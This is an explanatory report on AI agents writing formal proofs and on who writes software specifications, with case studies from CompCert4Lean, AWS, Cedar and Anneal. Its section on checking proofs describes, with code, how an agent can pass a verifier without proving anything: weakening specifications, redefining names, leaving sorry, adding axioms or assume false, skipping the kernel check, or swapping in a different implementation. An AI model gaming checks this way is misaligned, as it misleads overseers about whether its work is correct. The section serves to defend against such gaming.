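The last row covers a full-sized piece of software. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the core of CompCert, the verified C compiler, from Rocq, an older proof language, to Lean. One author directed many AI agents for about six weeks in August and September 2026. The first version of CompCert took about three person-years.

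The main theorem is that any assembly program the compiler produces has only observable behaviour that the original C program allows. The agents proved this and the rest of the 4,908 statements on the project's list.

CompCert already had specifications, but they were in Rocq. The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. The translated files compiled without errors. Then the first audit found that 1,091 theorem statements had become `True`, which left them in this form:

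```lean
theorem compiler_correct : True :=
  trivial
```

Lean accepts this, but it proves nothing about the compiler. Reviewing agents compared the translation with the Rocq original, and other agents repaired the errors. The team ran eleven broad rounds of review. Getting the statements right in this way used about 59% of the tokens, the units of text that models process, while the main proof stage used about 27%.

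The team then froze the statements and ran the loop, which accepted a proof only if its statement exactly matched the frozen one, the project still compiled and the proof used no extra assumptions. When the expert stopped the automatic stage, 471 proofs were still missing. The expert then guided agents through the remaining files, mostly by telling them what to work on next. Of the expert's 1,071 messages during the project, only three gave technical direction.

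One of the remaining theorems was false because the translation had dropped two assumptions about number formats. The agents proved a counterexample, which gave the team a good reason to repair the statement. The team did not allow anyone to change a statement just because agents had failed to prove it.

Nobody has proved that the Lean statements mean the same as the Rocq ones. The team relied on audits and on tests in which the old and new compilers produced identical intermediate code for 18,807 programs. Those tests check the compiler but not the theorem statements. The agents worked from completed Rocq proofs, so six weeks is not a good estimate of how long it would take to specify and verify a new compiler.

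### What to check before accepting a proof

An agent that must satisfy the verifier may do so without proving the theorem. People or their scripts should check four things before accepting a result.

The specification must be unchanged. If an agent can edit the contract, it can replace the postcondition with one that is always true. This Dafny program then passes as a sorting program:

```dafny
method Sort(a: seq<int>) returns (r: seq<int>)
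  ensures true   // was: in order, and a rearrangement of a
{ r := []; }
```

Comparing the AI's file with the frozen original catches changes to the specification. Serbanuta and colleagues require the two files to match byte for byte outside the proof. Ye and colleagues instead copy only the sections the agent was allowed to edit into a fresh copy of the project.

But an agent can also leave the theorem alone and change the meaning of a word in it. Lwin gives the example of `IsGreatest`, which normally says that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. An agent could define its own version in the part of the file where the theorem will look first:

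```lean
namespace Task
def IsGreatest (s : Set Nat) (a : Nat) : Prop :=
  a ∈ s   -- no longer says that nothing in s is larger
```

The theorem's text is unchanged, but it is now much easier to prove. The script therefore has to reject new definitions that change what the names in the specification refer to.

No goal may be left unproved. Lean lets people write `sorry` where a proof is missing so that they can work on other parts of the file. Lean gives a warning but still compiles it:

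```lean
theorem sort_correct : SortContract mySort := by
  sorry
```

A proof can have a gap in a minor result it relies on, so reading only the main proof isn't enough. Lwin ran Claude Code with Opus 5 at a high effort setting on VeriSoftBench. All 100 solutions passed the benchmark's own rules, but only 89 passed a stricter check of everything they depended on. The 11 failures don't necessarily mean the agent cheated, because some of the projects' existing results had gaps or relied on extra assumptions.

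The agent must not have added an unapproved assumption. In Lean, an axiom is a statement that the checker accepts without proof, and an agent could simply declare the theorem as one:

```lean
axiom trust_me : SortContract mySort
theorem sort_correct : SortContract mySort := trust_me
```

In Dafny, `assume false` has a similar effect, because anything follows from a contradiction. Zhao and colleagues found models using such assumptions. Lean can list every axiom a theorem depends on, including those used in earlier results, and the list also includes `sorry`. Wang and colleagues accept only Lean's three standard axioms, which are ordinary principles of mathematics. Serbanuta and colleagues apply the same rule.

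The proof must also pass an independent checker. A Lean file can contain settings and custom proof-writing code that affect how Lean processes it. One setting, meant for debugging, turns off the kernel's check:

```lean
set_option debug.skipKernelTC true
theorem sort_correct : SortContract mySort := by
  fake_proof   -- the agent's own code, which returns an invalid proof
```

A separate program that reads the finished proof and checks every step doesn't depend on that setting. It also protects against bugs in Lean's kernel, such as the one Lean's developers fixed in July 2026. Lwin used one such checker, nanoda, for two large verification projects. This kind of check is harder with Verus, which relies on an automated solver's answers.

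Even after these four checks, the computer may run a different program from the one in the proof. Lean lets people attach a faster version of a function for everyday use, and it doesn't check that the two versions agree:

```lean
def returnEmpty (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := []
@[implemented_by returnEmpty]
def mySort (xs : List Nat) : List Nat := xs.mergeSort
```

The proof is about merge sort, but the compiled program returns the empty list. The independent checker does not detect the mismatch because it checks only the mathematical definition. Lwin bans the feature that allows this mismatch, and Ye and colleagues screen for its misuse.

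People also need to know that the file they accept is the one that passed. In Lwin's system, a second agent that can't see the first one's reasoning compiles and reviews each solution. The system then ties the approval to a digital fingerprint of the file, so any later change to the file cancels the approval.

### What high scores show

The recent results are good evidence that AI agents can cheaply prove short programs correct when given a clear specification. Much of that evidence comes from companies testing their own products, but accepted proofs are easier to verify than most company claims because other people can run the checker. The evidence for larger projects is mixed. CompCert4Lean succeeded with an expert in charge and an existing proof to follow, while the best agent in *Vero* failed on 16 of 43 projects.

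These scores don't measure whether the specifications say what people want. The 1,091 theorems that said only `True` would all have counted as proved.

High proof scores also don't show that AI can write the specifications. On VeriContest in May, GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification from a problem's description 48% of the time. The later run that proved every theorem started from specifications that experts had already reviewed, so we can't tell from it whether that figure has improved.

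## Working out what is wanted: how often failures start there

The agents in the previous section all started from a finished specification. Before writing one, people have to work out what the software should do, and many engineers believe that most failures begin there. Berry, who teaches requirements engineering at the University of Waterloo, writes in *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software* that 50 to 85% of all defects in deployed software trace back to requirements that were missing, wrong or unnecessary. If so, a proof that a program meets its specification would leave most defects in place.

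### From wishes to a written requirement

The work starts with elicitation, which means asking everyone concerned what they need. Suppose a factory relies on its ordinary water supply to fight fires and wants an alarm in case the supply fails. The fire crew want the earliest possible warning, but the night shift don't want an alarm every time the pressure dips. Setting the alarm to go off at a higher pressure gives earlier warnings but also more false ones. Someone has to choose the exact pressure, since "reasonably early" has no meaning in a formal language.

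People also have to state what they assume about a program's surroundings. For example, a program can check whether water is available only by reading a pressure gauge, so its designers have to assume that the pressure drops whenever the supply fails.

*Control*, a chapter of *What Went Wrong?*, a book about industrial accidents, describes a site where someone shut off the water supply by mistake. The low-pressure alarm didn't sound because pressure was trapped in the pipe. The alarm's designers wanted to know when the supply was unavailable, but they had asked only for an alarm that detected low pressure, and it worked as they had asked.

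If a program had controlled that alarm, an AI could have proved this theorem about it:

```lean
theorem alarm_works (noWater alarm : Nat → Prop)
    (gauge : Nat → Nat) (limit : Nat)
    (program : ∀ t, gauge t < limit → alarm t)
    (pipe : ∀ t, noWater t → gauge t < limit) :
    ∀ t, noWater t → alarm t :=
  fun t h => program t (pipe t h)
```

Here `t` is a moment in time. `program` states that the alarm sounds whenever the gauge reads below the limit, and `pipe` states that the gauge reads below the limit whenever there is no water. Together they imply that the alarm sounds whenever there is no water, so Lean accepts the proof. The AI can prove the first statement from the code, but the second is about a pipe, and it is false when someone closes a valve and traps the pressure.

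A similar gap contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, and the flight software pushed the nose down. Prokop's *Historical Aerospace Software Errors Categorized to Influence Fault Tolerance* attributes the crashes to an unanticipated software response to faulty sensor input. Proving that the software responded correctly to every reading would not have helped if the specification assumed the readings were accurate.

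In the alarm case, the designers misstated their intent. If everyone had agreed on a limit of 40 and someone had typed 4, the error would have been in formalising the intent, because the plain-language requirement would have been right and the formula wrong. The proof checker detects neither kind of error. One way to tell them apart is to read the requirement back in ordinary words to the people who asked for it. If they object to the words, the stated intent is wrong, but if they accept the words and the formula means something else, the formalisation is wrong.

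### What the failure records show

Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, studied software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of these, 87 on Voyager and 122 on Galileo could have had significant or catastrophic effects. For each one, Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake had caused it, and what flaw in the development process had made the mistake likely.

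In about half the cases, the software performed a required function incorrectly. In others it left out an operation, often a check that incoming data were plausible, or used a wrong limit. All these faults occurred mainly because developers had not recognised or understood the requirements. Faults in the connections between components came mostly from poor communication between teams.

Missing requirements played a part in nearly half of the errors that involved recognising requirements. In some of the rest, developers may have misread an existing requirement. A proof could have caught those mistakes if whoever wrote the formal specification had read the requirement correctly. Lutz's figures support the view that serious errors start early, but they don't show that a proof would have missed all of them.

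The sample is also limited to errors that testers caught before launch, so none of them caused an accident. These errors had survived until late testing, and earlier checks may have removed more coding mistakes than requirements mistakes. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reports that people continue to discover requirements for complicated systems such as spacecraft after deployment.

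The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the UK's workplace safety regulator, analysed 34 incidents involving control systems. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* lists the primary causes.

| Primary cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Inadequate specification | 44% |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% |
| Design and implementation | 15% |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% |
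| Installation and commissioning | 6% |

The 44% is 15 of 34 incidents. Even if HSE had picked the incidents at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 29% to 61%. HSE used these cases to show that people could have prevented obvious defects, so the selection may favour mistakes that look obvious afterwards. HSE's *Out of control* (2003) kept the analysis from the 1995 edition, so the incidents date from 1995 or earlier. Control systems also include sensors, valves and wiring, so the 44% is not a figure for software alone.

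Prokop, who works at NASA, compiled a newer list of 55 incidents from 1962 to 2023, about 90% of them in aerospace. In 40% of the incidents, nobody had written code to handle the situation that arose, often because the requirements didn't mention it. Ordinary programming mistakes account for 18%. Prokop judges that in another 16%, nobody could reasonably have foreseen the problem, but acknowledges that these labels are subjective. The 737 MAX crashes are labeled unforeseeable, for example, although engineers know that sensors fail.

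Accident lists like these cover severe failures, mostly in industries that test their code heavily. Testing removes many programming mistakes before anyone gets hurt, so a larger share of the remaining accidents come from causes that testers didn't think of. The records can also be incomplete. Leveson, who studies system safety at MIT, found that several official reports on spacecraft accidents implicated the software, but the investigators never looked into how it was developed.

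### What practitioners report

Surveys cover ordinary projects as well as disasters. In *Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering*, Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues (2016) analysed answers from 228 companies in ten countries. They asked each respondent to pick the five most critical problems with requirements from a list of 21, and to say which of these had been a major cause of project failure.

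| Problem | Respondents who put it in their top five | Respondents who called it a major cause of project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 43 |
| Poor communication with the customer | 93 (41%) | 45 |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 39 |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 28 |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 24 |

The survey collected opinions, usually from one person per company, and the researchers chose whom to invite. All 21 problems concern requirements or the conditions in which people gather them, so the survey can't show whether requirements cause more trouble than coding does. A project can also fail because it runs out of money, with no fault in the software.

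The answers are more useful for showing what formal specifications could improve. When a requirement is so abstract that people read it in several ways, writing it formally forces them to choose one. Formal writing helps little with the most common complaint, requirements that nobody has mentioned. In an earlier analysis of the Austrian and Brazilian answers, the same group found that respondents often blamed incomplete requirements on poorly qualified staff, inexperience and unfamiliarity with the customer's field.

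### Whether late corrections cost more

Engineers often justify working out requirements carefully by saying that a mistake in them takes many times more effort to fix later. A well-known 1981 chart by the software engineer Barry Boehm shows this effort rising about 40-fold by acceptance testing, when users try out the finished product.

Berry multiplies the normal cost of a change by ten when people discover the error during programming. If writing a program costs *C*, and 10% of it has to change because programmers started before they knew the requirements, the changes cost 10 × 0.1 × *C* = *C*, which doubles the total to 2*C*. Berry concludes that starting early is not worth the risk.

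But the factor of ten has weak support. Berry takes it from the median of a table that NASA researchers compiled. Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, traced the table's nine rows to their sources and found that only Boehm's came from real project data and that four were fictitious examples. Berry adds some newer results to the table, including a 2016 study of a car-software project at Bosch, in which the cost had risen 4.9-fold by coding and 6.7-fold by testing, a far smaller increase than Boehm's.

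Menzies and colleagues also looked for the effect in 171 projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time to the minute. The median time to deal with a requirements error was 13 minutes at the first review of the requirements and 24 minutes, or 1.85 times as long, during system testing. The slowest tenth of corrections took at least 42 minutes at the first review and 126 minutes during system testing. Nearly all the differences between stages were too small relative to the variation in the data to be statistically significant.

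This is good evidence that a steep rise is not a general law, but it doesn't show that late errors have only minor consequences. The projects were mostly small, with a median team of six and a median length of about two months. All the teams used a method with frequent reviews, and two of the four researchers worked for the institute that promotes it. The data also stop at delivery, and developers' time logs would not include the losses from a crash that reveals a missing requirement.

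Berry hypothesizes that correcting AI-written code will take people even more work than correcting their own, because they first have to study code they didn't write. This still needs testing, and the extra work matters less if an AI can rewrite both the program and the proof after people correct the requirement.

### Bugs in systems that people had proved correct

Most of the software in these records had no proof, so the records can't directly show which errors remain after a proof. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) provide more direct evidence in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. They examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several computers keep copies of the same data. The computers follow a protocol, a set of rules for keeping the copies consistent when messages go missing or a machine crashes. Such protocols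 are notoriously hard to get right, and all three systems had machine-checked proofs.

Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months reading code and running tests, and found 16 bugs, none of them in the implementation of a protocol.

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and disk | 11 | Verdi erased its old backup before saving the new one, so a crash in between lost data |
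| Specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice |
| Verification tools | 3 | One of IronFleet's tools reported success after the prover had crashed |

Many of the 11 bugs in the connecting code resemble the firefighting alarm. The proof of Chapar's protocol, for instance, was valid for a reliable network, but the system sent its messages by a method that can lose or duplicate them. When the network delivered an old message twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data.

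The two specification bugs show the difference between formalisation and intent. In one of Chapar's test programs, a user uploads a photo and then posts a message about it. The program was supposed to check that anyone who could see the message could also see the photo, but the developers wrote `post` where they meant `photo`, so the check always passed. Everyone agreed that this was a mistake in formalising the requirement, and the developers accepted the correction.

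Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of IronFleet to switch off the code that discards duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. They called this a bug because most applications rely on the system to carry out each request exactly once. The developers replied that they had known about the gap and that, as they understood the required property, it did not include exactly-once execution. They added a comment to the code saying so. The proof couldn't settle the disagreement, which was about what the system should do.

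For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues sampled 555 bug reports from four widely used, unverified distributed systems. Twelve concerned the protocols, and every system had at least one. The researchers warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users. Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, objects that a fair test would spend the same resources on another way of finding bugs. This is a good objection to any claim that proofs are the best use of effort, but finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems in eight months is still strong evidence that the proofs worked for the part they covered.

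### How many failures a proof could have prevented

Prokop's list allows a rough estimate because it labels each incident by whether code was missing, where the error was, and whether it was an ordinary programming mistake. Together, those labels divide the 55 incidents as follows.

| What went wrong | Incidents | Could a proof about the program have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| Programming mistake in the code | 8 (15%) | Probably, with a suitable specification |
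| Other faulty logic in existing code | 11 (20%) | Only if the specification ruled out the behaviour |
| Other cases of missing code | 21 (38%) | Usually not, unless someone had stated the requirement |
| Wrong data, commands or sensor input | 15 (27%) | Usually not, unless the specification required suitable checks |

On this count, proofs could have prevented 15% to 35% of the incidents. HSE's 15% figure for design and implementation is at the bottom of that range, although it includes hardware.

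The true share could be lower. In 1997, NASA's Pathfinder mission to Mars had trouble because a low-priority task held up a more important one. A specification that only relates outputs to inputs would not have covered such delays. The share also depends on how much of a system people choose to verify. About 2% of the 555 bugs reported in the unproved distributed systems were in the protocols and 41% were in the code that stores data on each machine, so proving only the protocols would have left nearly all the reported bugs in place.

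It could also be higher, because people don't always need to foresee the exact situation that the missing code should have handled. In 2007, F-22 fighter jets lost navigation and communication when they crossed the International Date Line. Prokop asks whether anyone should have written a requirement about the date line, but a more general requirement would have been enough. If engineers had specified that navigation must work at every longitude, the proof would have failed at the date line, even if none of them had thought of it.

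We can learn little from these records about errors in formalisation, because few of the projects are known to have had a formal specification. Such errors do occur, including in shared cryptographic specifications and in specifications drafted by models, and each one means that a proof can prevent fewer failures.

Berry's range of 50 to 85% therefore goes beyond what these studies support. Requirements are a leading cause of severe failures, and 40 to 45% is a fair reading of the HSE and NASA lists, but neither list represents software in general. The estimate that proofs could prevent 15 to 35% of failures has the same weakness. In ordinary business software, where people test less, programming mistakes probably cause a larger share of failures, so proofs could prevent more of them. The share could differ again for AI-written code, and these studies don't measure it.

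## Choosing who writes the specification: practice in industry

Whoever writes a specification has to know what the software is for and how to express that in a formal language. Few people know both, so some organisations teach their product engineers to write specifications, and others employ specialists or hire an outside firm. Subject experts sometimes supply the content. For example, Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* describes specifications that engineers derive from published cryptographic standards.

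Most published evidence comes from organisations that judged their own work a success, and the people who did the work usually wrote the account. Teams that try formal methods and give up rarely publish. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, has published several detailed accounts, so most of the figures below come from its staff.

### Engineers who specify their own designs

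Since 2011, AWS engineers have used TLA+, a language for describing a system as the set of all sequences of steps it may take. *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (Newcombe, Rath and colleagues, 2015) reports that seven teams had applied it to ten large systems.

An engineer begins by stating what must go right. A safety property states what the system must never do, such as lose data that it has confirmed storing. A liveness property states what it must eventually do, such as answer every request. The engineer then describes the design and the events it has to withstand, including network errors, crashes and actions by human operators. A tool called a model checker tries every possible order of those events and reports any that breaks a property. Unlike a proof, this check covers only a system of limited size, with a few machines and a few pieces of data.

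Rath designed the part of the DynamoDB database that keeps copies of customers' data, tested it extensively and wrote informal proofs by hand. Rath then learned TLA+ and wrote the specification in a couple of weeks. The model checker, running on ten machines, found a sequence of 35 steps that could lose data, which design reviews, code reviews and testing had all missed.

Newcombe and colleagues list results for six components.

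| Component | Lines of specification | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S3 storage: network algorithm | 804 | Two bugs, and more in proposed optimisations |
| S3 storage: moving data in the background | 645 | One bug, and another in the first proposed fix |
| DynamoDB: replication | 939 | Three bugs |
| EBS virtual disks: volume management | 102 | Three bugs |
| Lock manager: shared data structure | 223 | No bugs found, one missed |
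| Lock manager: replication | 318 | One bug, and confirmation that an optimisation was safe |

That makes ten bugs in about 3,000 lines of specification, not counting those in proposed changes. The engineers missed the bug in the lock manager because it was a liveness bug and they had checked only safety. Their specification was too weak, since a service that never responds can satisfy a safety property.

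Newcombe and colleagues write that engineers, from new recruits to the most senior, learned TLA+ from scratch and got useful results in two to three weeks, some of them in their own time and without training. One engineer, Munteanu, spent two weeks learning the language and specifying an algorithm with a known bug that had surfaced only after months of testing. The model checker found the bug in seconds and showed that the fix the team had already designed and reviewed didn't work.

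Beginners were soon able to teach others. Zhang, who specified the S3 network algorithm, helped engineers on other S3 teams write their first specifications. To win colleagues over, the group at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof", and called TLA+ "exhaustively testable pseudo-code".

These specifications described designs, and programmers then wrote the code by hand. Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how anyone knew that the code matched the verified design. Newcombe and colleagues answered that they didn't know. They also had no practical way to predict some failures that involve no logical error, such as when a server slows down briefly, its clients retry their requests, and the extra load slows it further.

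### Why AWS added a second language

Ten years later, *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS* (Brooker and Desai, 2025) gave a less encouraging account of how long engineers take to learn TLA+. As AWS took formal methods beyond the first teams, many engineers struggled to learn the language and become productive with it. Brooker and Desai think this was because TLA+ looks more like mathematics than like the programming languages most developers know.

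Brooker co-wrote both papers, so differing standards between authors don't explain the change. The early users were probably unusual. Several taught themselves, and others had a bug or a deadline that made the effort worthwhile. Brooker (2022) recalls that some colleagues didn't believe they could make software correct, while others hadn't yet had enough trouble to think they needed help. So two to three weeks is a fair estimate for a motivated volunteer, but a company that asked all its engineers to write specifications should expect to wait longer.

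AWS found a more approachable language in P, which Desai and others published in 2013 and AWS has developed since 2019. In P, engineers describe a design as a set of state machines that send each other messages. A state machine is a component with a fixed list of situations it can be in and rules for moving between them. Most Amazon developers already build software from small services that exchange messages, so they find this way of thinking familiar. The S3 team used P when it changed the storage service so that anyone who reads an object after a write gets the new version, and it removed several design bugs early on.

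In 2023 AWS also built PObserve, which partly addresses the question engineers had asked about TLA+. It checks whether the P specification allows the events logged by a running system. The check covers only what has happened, so it is weaker than a proof about the code, but a mismatch can reveal an error in either the specification or the program.

### Cedar

AWS considers proofs worth the effort for software that controls access to other software. Cedar is a language for writing permission rules, called policies. When someone tries to open a file or delete a record, the application calls Cedar's authorisation engine to decide whether to allow it. Policies can grant access (`permit`) or remove it (`forbid`).

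Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues (2024), in *How We Built Cedar*, explain that the team writes each main component twice. One version is a short model in Lean, which serves as the specification. The other is the production code in Rust, which runs faster and produces helpful error messages. The heart of the model's authorisation rule looks like this, in simplified form:

```lean
if forbids.isEmpty && !permits.isEmpty
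then .allow
else .deny
```

Here `forbids` and `permits` are the `forbid` and `permit` policies that apply to the request. Cedar allows the request if no `forbid` policy applies and at least one `permit` policy does.

The team then proves theorems about the model, including that Cedar denies a request whenever any `forbid` policy applies to it and that the order of the policies makes no difference. The hardest proof shows that if the validator, which checks policies before anyone uses them, accepts a policy, that policy will never cause a type error, such as testing whether one user is less than another.

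The model has 1,673 lines and the production Rust has 15,693, although the Rust includes parts that nobody has modelled. The proofs add 5,714 lines, which reviewers don't have to read.

No proof connects the model to the Rust code. Instead, the team generates millions of random policies and requests, runs both on them and investigates every disagreement. *Your Code Has Bugs. Lean4 Has Proofs* (Pant, 2026) reports that the team was running about 100 million of these tests each night by 2026. The team also tests some properties of the Rust code directly, such as whether a policy stays the same when the software prints it and reads it back.

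| How the team found the bugs | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| While writing proofs about the model | 4 | The validator could run forever on some policies |
| By comparing the Rust code with the model | 10 | The Rust code accepted a number format in network addresses that the model rejected |
| By testing properties of the Rust code | 11 | The formatter deleted comments |

Disselkoen and colleagues also list nine bugs that the tests missed. One was the bug that could make the validator run forever, which the tests missed because random inputs were extremely unlikely to include a policy that triggered it. Others were in parts of the software that the tests didn't reach.

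When the two versions disagreed, the model was sometimes wrong. For example, it rejected `::`, a valid network address. In another case, neither was clearly wrong. An early version of Cedar could report the length of text, but the model and the Rust code counted different things, and the number of bytes in a text may differ from the number of characters a reader sees. The team decided the feature would confuse people and removed it.

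Writing everything twice therefore tests the specification too. It works best if the two versions come from people who understand the requirement independently. If the whole team shares a misunderstanding, both versions will contain it and no test will show a difference.

Disselkoen and colleagues considered proving the Rust code correct, but in 2024 they judged that verification tools couldn't handle enough of Rust. They also considered running the Lean version in production, but few developers know Lean. Both obstacles are smaller now. Microsoft verifies production Rust in Lean, and AI agents can write many of the proofs.

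### Working out what an old system does

AWS used a different method to replace the engine that controls access to its own services. That engine handles a billion requests a second, and customers rely on its exact behaviour, so the company intended the new engine to make the same decisions as the old one. *Formally Verified Cloud-Scale Authorization*, by Chakarov, Geldenhuys and colleagues, describes how the team recovered a specification from the old Java code and its documentation, and wrote it in Dafny.

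They checked the specification in three ways:

- They proved 52 statements that they expected to be true of it, such as that an explicit denial overrides any permission.
- They made the specification executable and ran the old engine's tests on it.
- They ran the new engine alongside the old one on real requests, without letting it affect the decisions, and compared the answers.

The real requests exposed rare cases where the specification was wrong and that the earlier tests had all missed. The team went through eight versions before the two engines agreed on 10¹⁵ requests, about twelve days of traffic at a billion requests a second. AWS switched to the new engine in 2024 without incident, and it ran three times as fast as the old one.

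The project took four years. A third of the effort went into the specification, the program and the proofs together, a third into a compiler that turns Dafny into readable Java, and a third into testing and validation. The team wanted readable Java because the engineers who ran the old engine didn't know Dafny. They could review the generated code in a language they used every day, which helped persuade them to launch it.

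Specialists wrote the specification, and people who knew the old system checked the result in a form they could read. Other organisations could divide the work this way, but the tests require an old system whose answers everyone accepts. A new product has no such system to compare with, so people have to decide for themselves what should happen in rare cases.

### Turning policies into logic

The Cedar team specifies the engine, but Cedar's users write the policies, which are also specifications because they define who may do what in a particular application. These users are application developers or administrators who may know nothing about formal logic, so Cedar's syntax resembles ordinary language.

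A typo can disable a Cedar policy. Suppose an administrator writes a `forbid` policy to stop anyone except a list's owner from deleting it, but types `pwner` for `owner`. Evaluating the policy causes an error because the attribute `pwner` doesn't exist. Cedar ignores policies that cause errors, so the ban has no effect. The validator catches this mistake if the administrator has supplied a schema, which describes the attributes that each kind of object has.

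The validator can't catch a policy that is well formed but grants the wrong access, so the Cedar team built a tool that translates policies into logical formulas. An automated solver can then compare two sets of policies by searching for a request that one set allows and the other denies. If none exists, the sets are equivalent. According to *SymCert*, people can also use the translation to check that a policy never grants unintended access.

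Suppose a to-do list application lets a list's readers and editors view it. A developer tidying up the policies accidentally leaves out the editors. The solver would produce an editor's request to view the list, which the old policies allow and the new ones don't. The reviewer then has to decide whether editors should be able to view the list, and someone who knows the application can do that without reading any formulas.

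A check for unintended access requires more of the reviewer, who has to state which access is unintended. If a company bars contractors from seeing salaries but nobody enters that rule, the solver cannot detect that a policy violates it. The translation also starts from Cedar policies, so if the company's rules exist only as prose in a staff handbook, someone still has to write them in Cedar and check that their meaning hasn't changed.

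### Specialist teams and outside firms

A specialist verification team proved the seL4 kernel correct using the Isabelle/HOL proof assistant. The kernel's specification and proof were about 20 times as long as its code, compared with about 5 times for AWS's authorisation engine, according to Chakarov and colleagues. Specialists were the obvious choice for seL4 because few other people could have written proofs on that scale. The case for a large specialist team is weaker now that AI agents can write many of the proofs.

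Separate verification teams also have trouble finding out what the code should do. Hassan (2022), in *Kani*, reproduces the opening of a 2020 report by Chong, Cook and colleagues, who spent four years verifying C programs at AWS. They explain that developers know why and under what conditions their code is correct, but rarely write this down. A verification team has to reconstruct it, which slows the work.

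Chong and colleagues therefore wrote the specifications in the developers' own programming language, stored them with the code and ran the proofs automatically whenever the code changed. One full-time verification engineer and two interns specified and verified 171 functions of a C library in 24 weeks, about seven a week. Developers first asked the specialists for help writing specifications for new code, and later began writing their own. A few specialists worked partly as teachers, which a company can afford more easily than a specialist for every product.

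Companies without specialists can hire outside ones. *From Rust Source Code to Mathematical Proof* describes how Runtime Verification, a firm that sells verification, works on clients' Rust code. When the tools can't handle a function, the firm may rewrite it in an equivalent form and verify the new version. Hiring such a firm immediately gives clients trained people who have no stake in the original code. But outsiders know even less about the developers' reasons than an internal team does. The client also has to be sure that the rewritten function is equivalent to the one it runs.

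### Anneal

Google's Anneal takes the opposite approach, in which developers write the specification in the source file while writing the code. It deals with memory safety in Rust. The Rust compiler rejects ordinary code that could misuse memory, for example by reading data that the program has already discarded. Developers who need more control can mark code as `unsafe`, but they must then make sure themselves that it uses memory properly. About two-thirds of vulnerabilities in the Rust ecosystem come from `unsafe` code, according to slides by Lean (2026).

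At present, developers explain in prose comments why their unsafe code is safe, and no tool checks the explanation. With Anneal they write the conditions in Lean inside the same comments. One of Rust's unsafe functions divides one whole number by another on the assumption that the division is possible and leaves no remainder. In Anneal, its precondition takes two lines:

```text
requires(nonzero): rhs != 0
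requires(divides): self % rhs == 0
```

The function divides `self` by `rhs`. If a program uses it to divide 1 by 0, Anneal reports that it can't prove the first condition, whereas Rust on its own would accept the program.

*Anneal* argues that programmers already have reasons for believing their code is correct, so writing a specification only makes those reasons explicit. It expects people to run the check as often as they compile, so they would see a mistake moments after making it. Specifications would also stay up to date because they sit next to the code.

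Chong and colleagues' experience at AWS supports this argument, since developers there began to write specifications once doing so fitted into their usual work. However, they wrote them in a language they already knew, whereas Lean is closer to TLA+, which many AWS engineers found too mathematical. The two conditions above are easy enough to read, but in another of Anneal's examples, the proof for a one-line division function takes nine lines of dense Lean. Anneal's developers also intend AI agents to use the tool. They report that Google's coding agent, Antigravity, has written unsafe Rust code and proved it sound, but they give no success rate.

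Anneal is too new for anyone to judge how well the arrangement works. Its developers call it "pre-alpha" and warn that parts of it are broken or unsound, so it may accept code that is not safe. It also can't analyse code in other languages. If a Rust program calls a C function, the developer has to assert what that function does, and Anneal accepts the assertion without proof. The AWS authorisation team similarly had to write 1,557 lines describing how Java's libraries behave. Such assertions belong to the trusted base, so reviewers have to read them along with the specification.

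### Knowledge, independence and cost

The people who design a system usually know best what it must withstand. Rath could specify DynamoDB's replication in a couple of weeks partly because Rath had designed it. When an AI writes the code, though, nobody has the detailed understanding that Chong and colleagues found hard to reconstruct. Engineers still know what customers need and how the system's parts depend on each other, which is what a specification should express. But they no longer know why each line is there, which was one of their advantages over a specialist.

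An implementer who writes the specification may also repeat their own mistakes in it. Lamport's *Industrial Use of TLA+* includes a report on chip design at Intel. In the parts of the design that engineers had verified early, only one bug of its kind reached the finished chip. It got through because someone had accepted an unfounded claim that two parts would never interact. A person who hadn't worked on the chip might have asked for evidence.

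AWS has a little evidence that engineers can write good specifications of systems they didn't design. Newcombe specified a replication system that another engineer had designed, and understood it well enough to propose a much faster version. Newcombe and a colleague, Deardeuff, also independently specified the same algorithm. Their specifications looked quite different, but both revealed the same critical bug. One algorithm specified by two enthusiasts doesn't show that any two engineers would agree.

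If a person writes the specification and an AI writes the code, the two are independent from the start. That benefit is lost when one agent writes both, as Antigravity could with Anneal, unless a person checks the conditions as well as the result. Without that check, the agent could give unsafe code a precondition that makes its own proof easy but that callers can't meet.

The work described in these accounts took from a few weeks for one TLA+ specification to four years for the authorisation engine. These times aren't directly comparable, because the engine's team also had to write the program, the proofs and a compiler. Brooker and Desai argue that companies get more return on their effort when they use one specification for several purposes, such as checking a design, monitoring the live system and testing a proposed speed-up. In the Aurora database, engineers used models in P and TLA+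 to find a way to save half a network round trip on each distributed commit, the step that makes a change permanent across several machines.

The supply of trained people may be harder to increase than the budget. Brooker and Desai report that even leading universities rarely teach basic formal reasoning, so most graduates lack it. They name the steep learning curve and the need for specialised knowledge as the main barriers to wider use of formal methods. They expect AI assistants to help developers write formal models and specifications. Engineers would then need less fluency to write a specification, but they would still have to read it well enough to notice a missing requirement, such as liveness in the lock manager example.

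## Reusing specifications others have written

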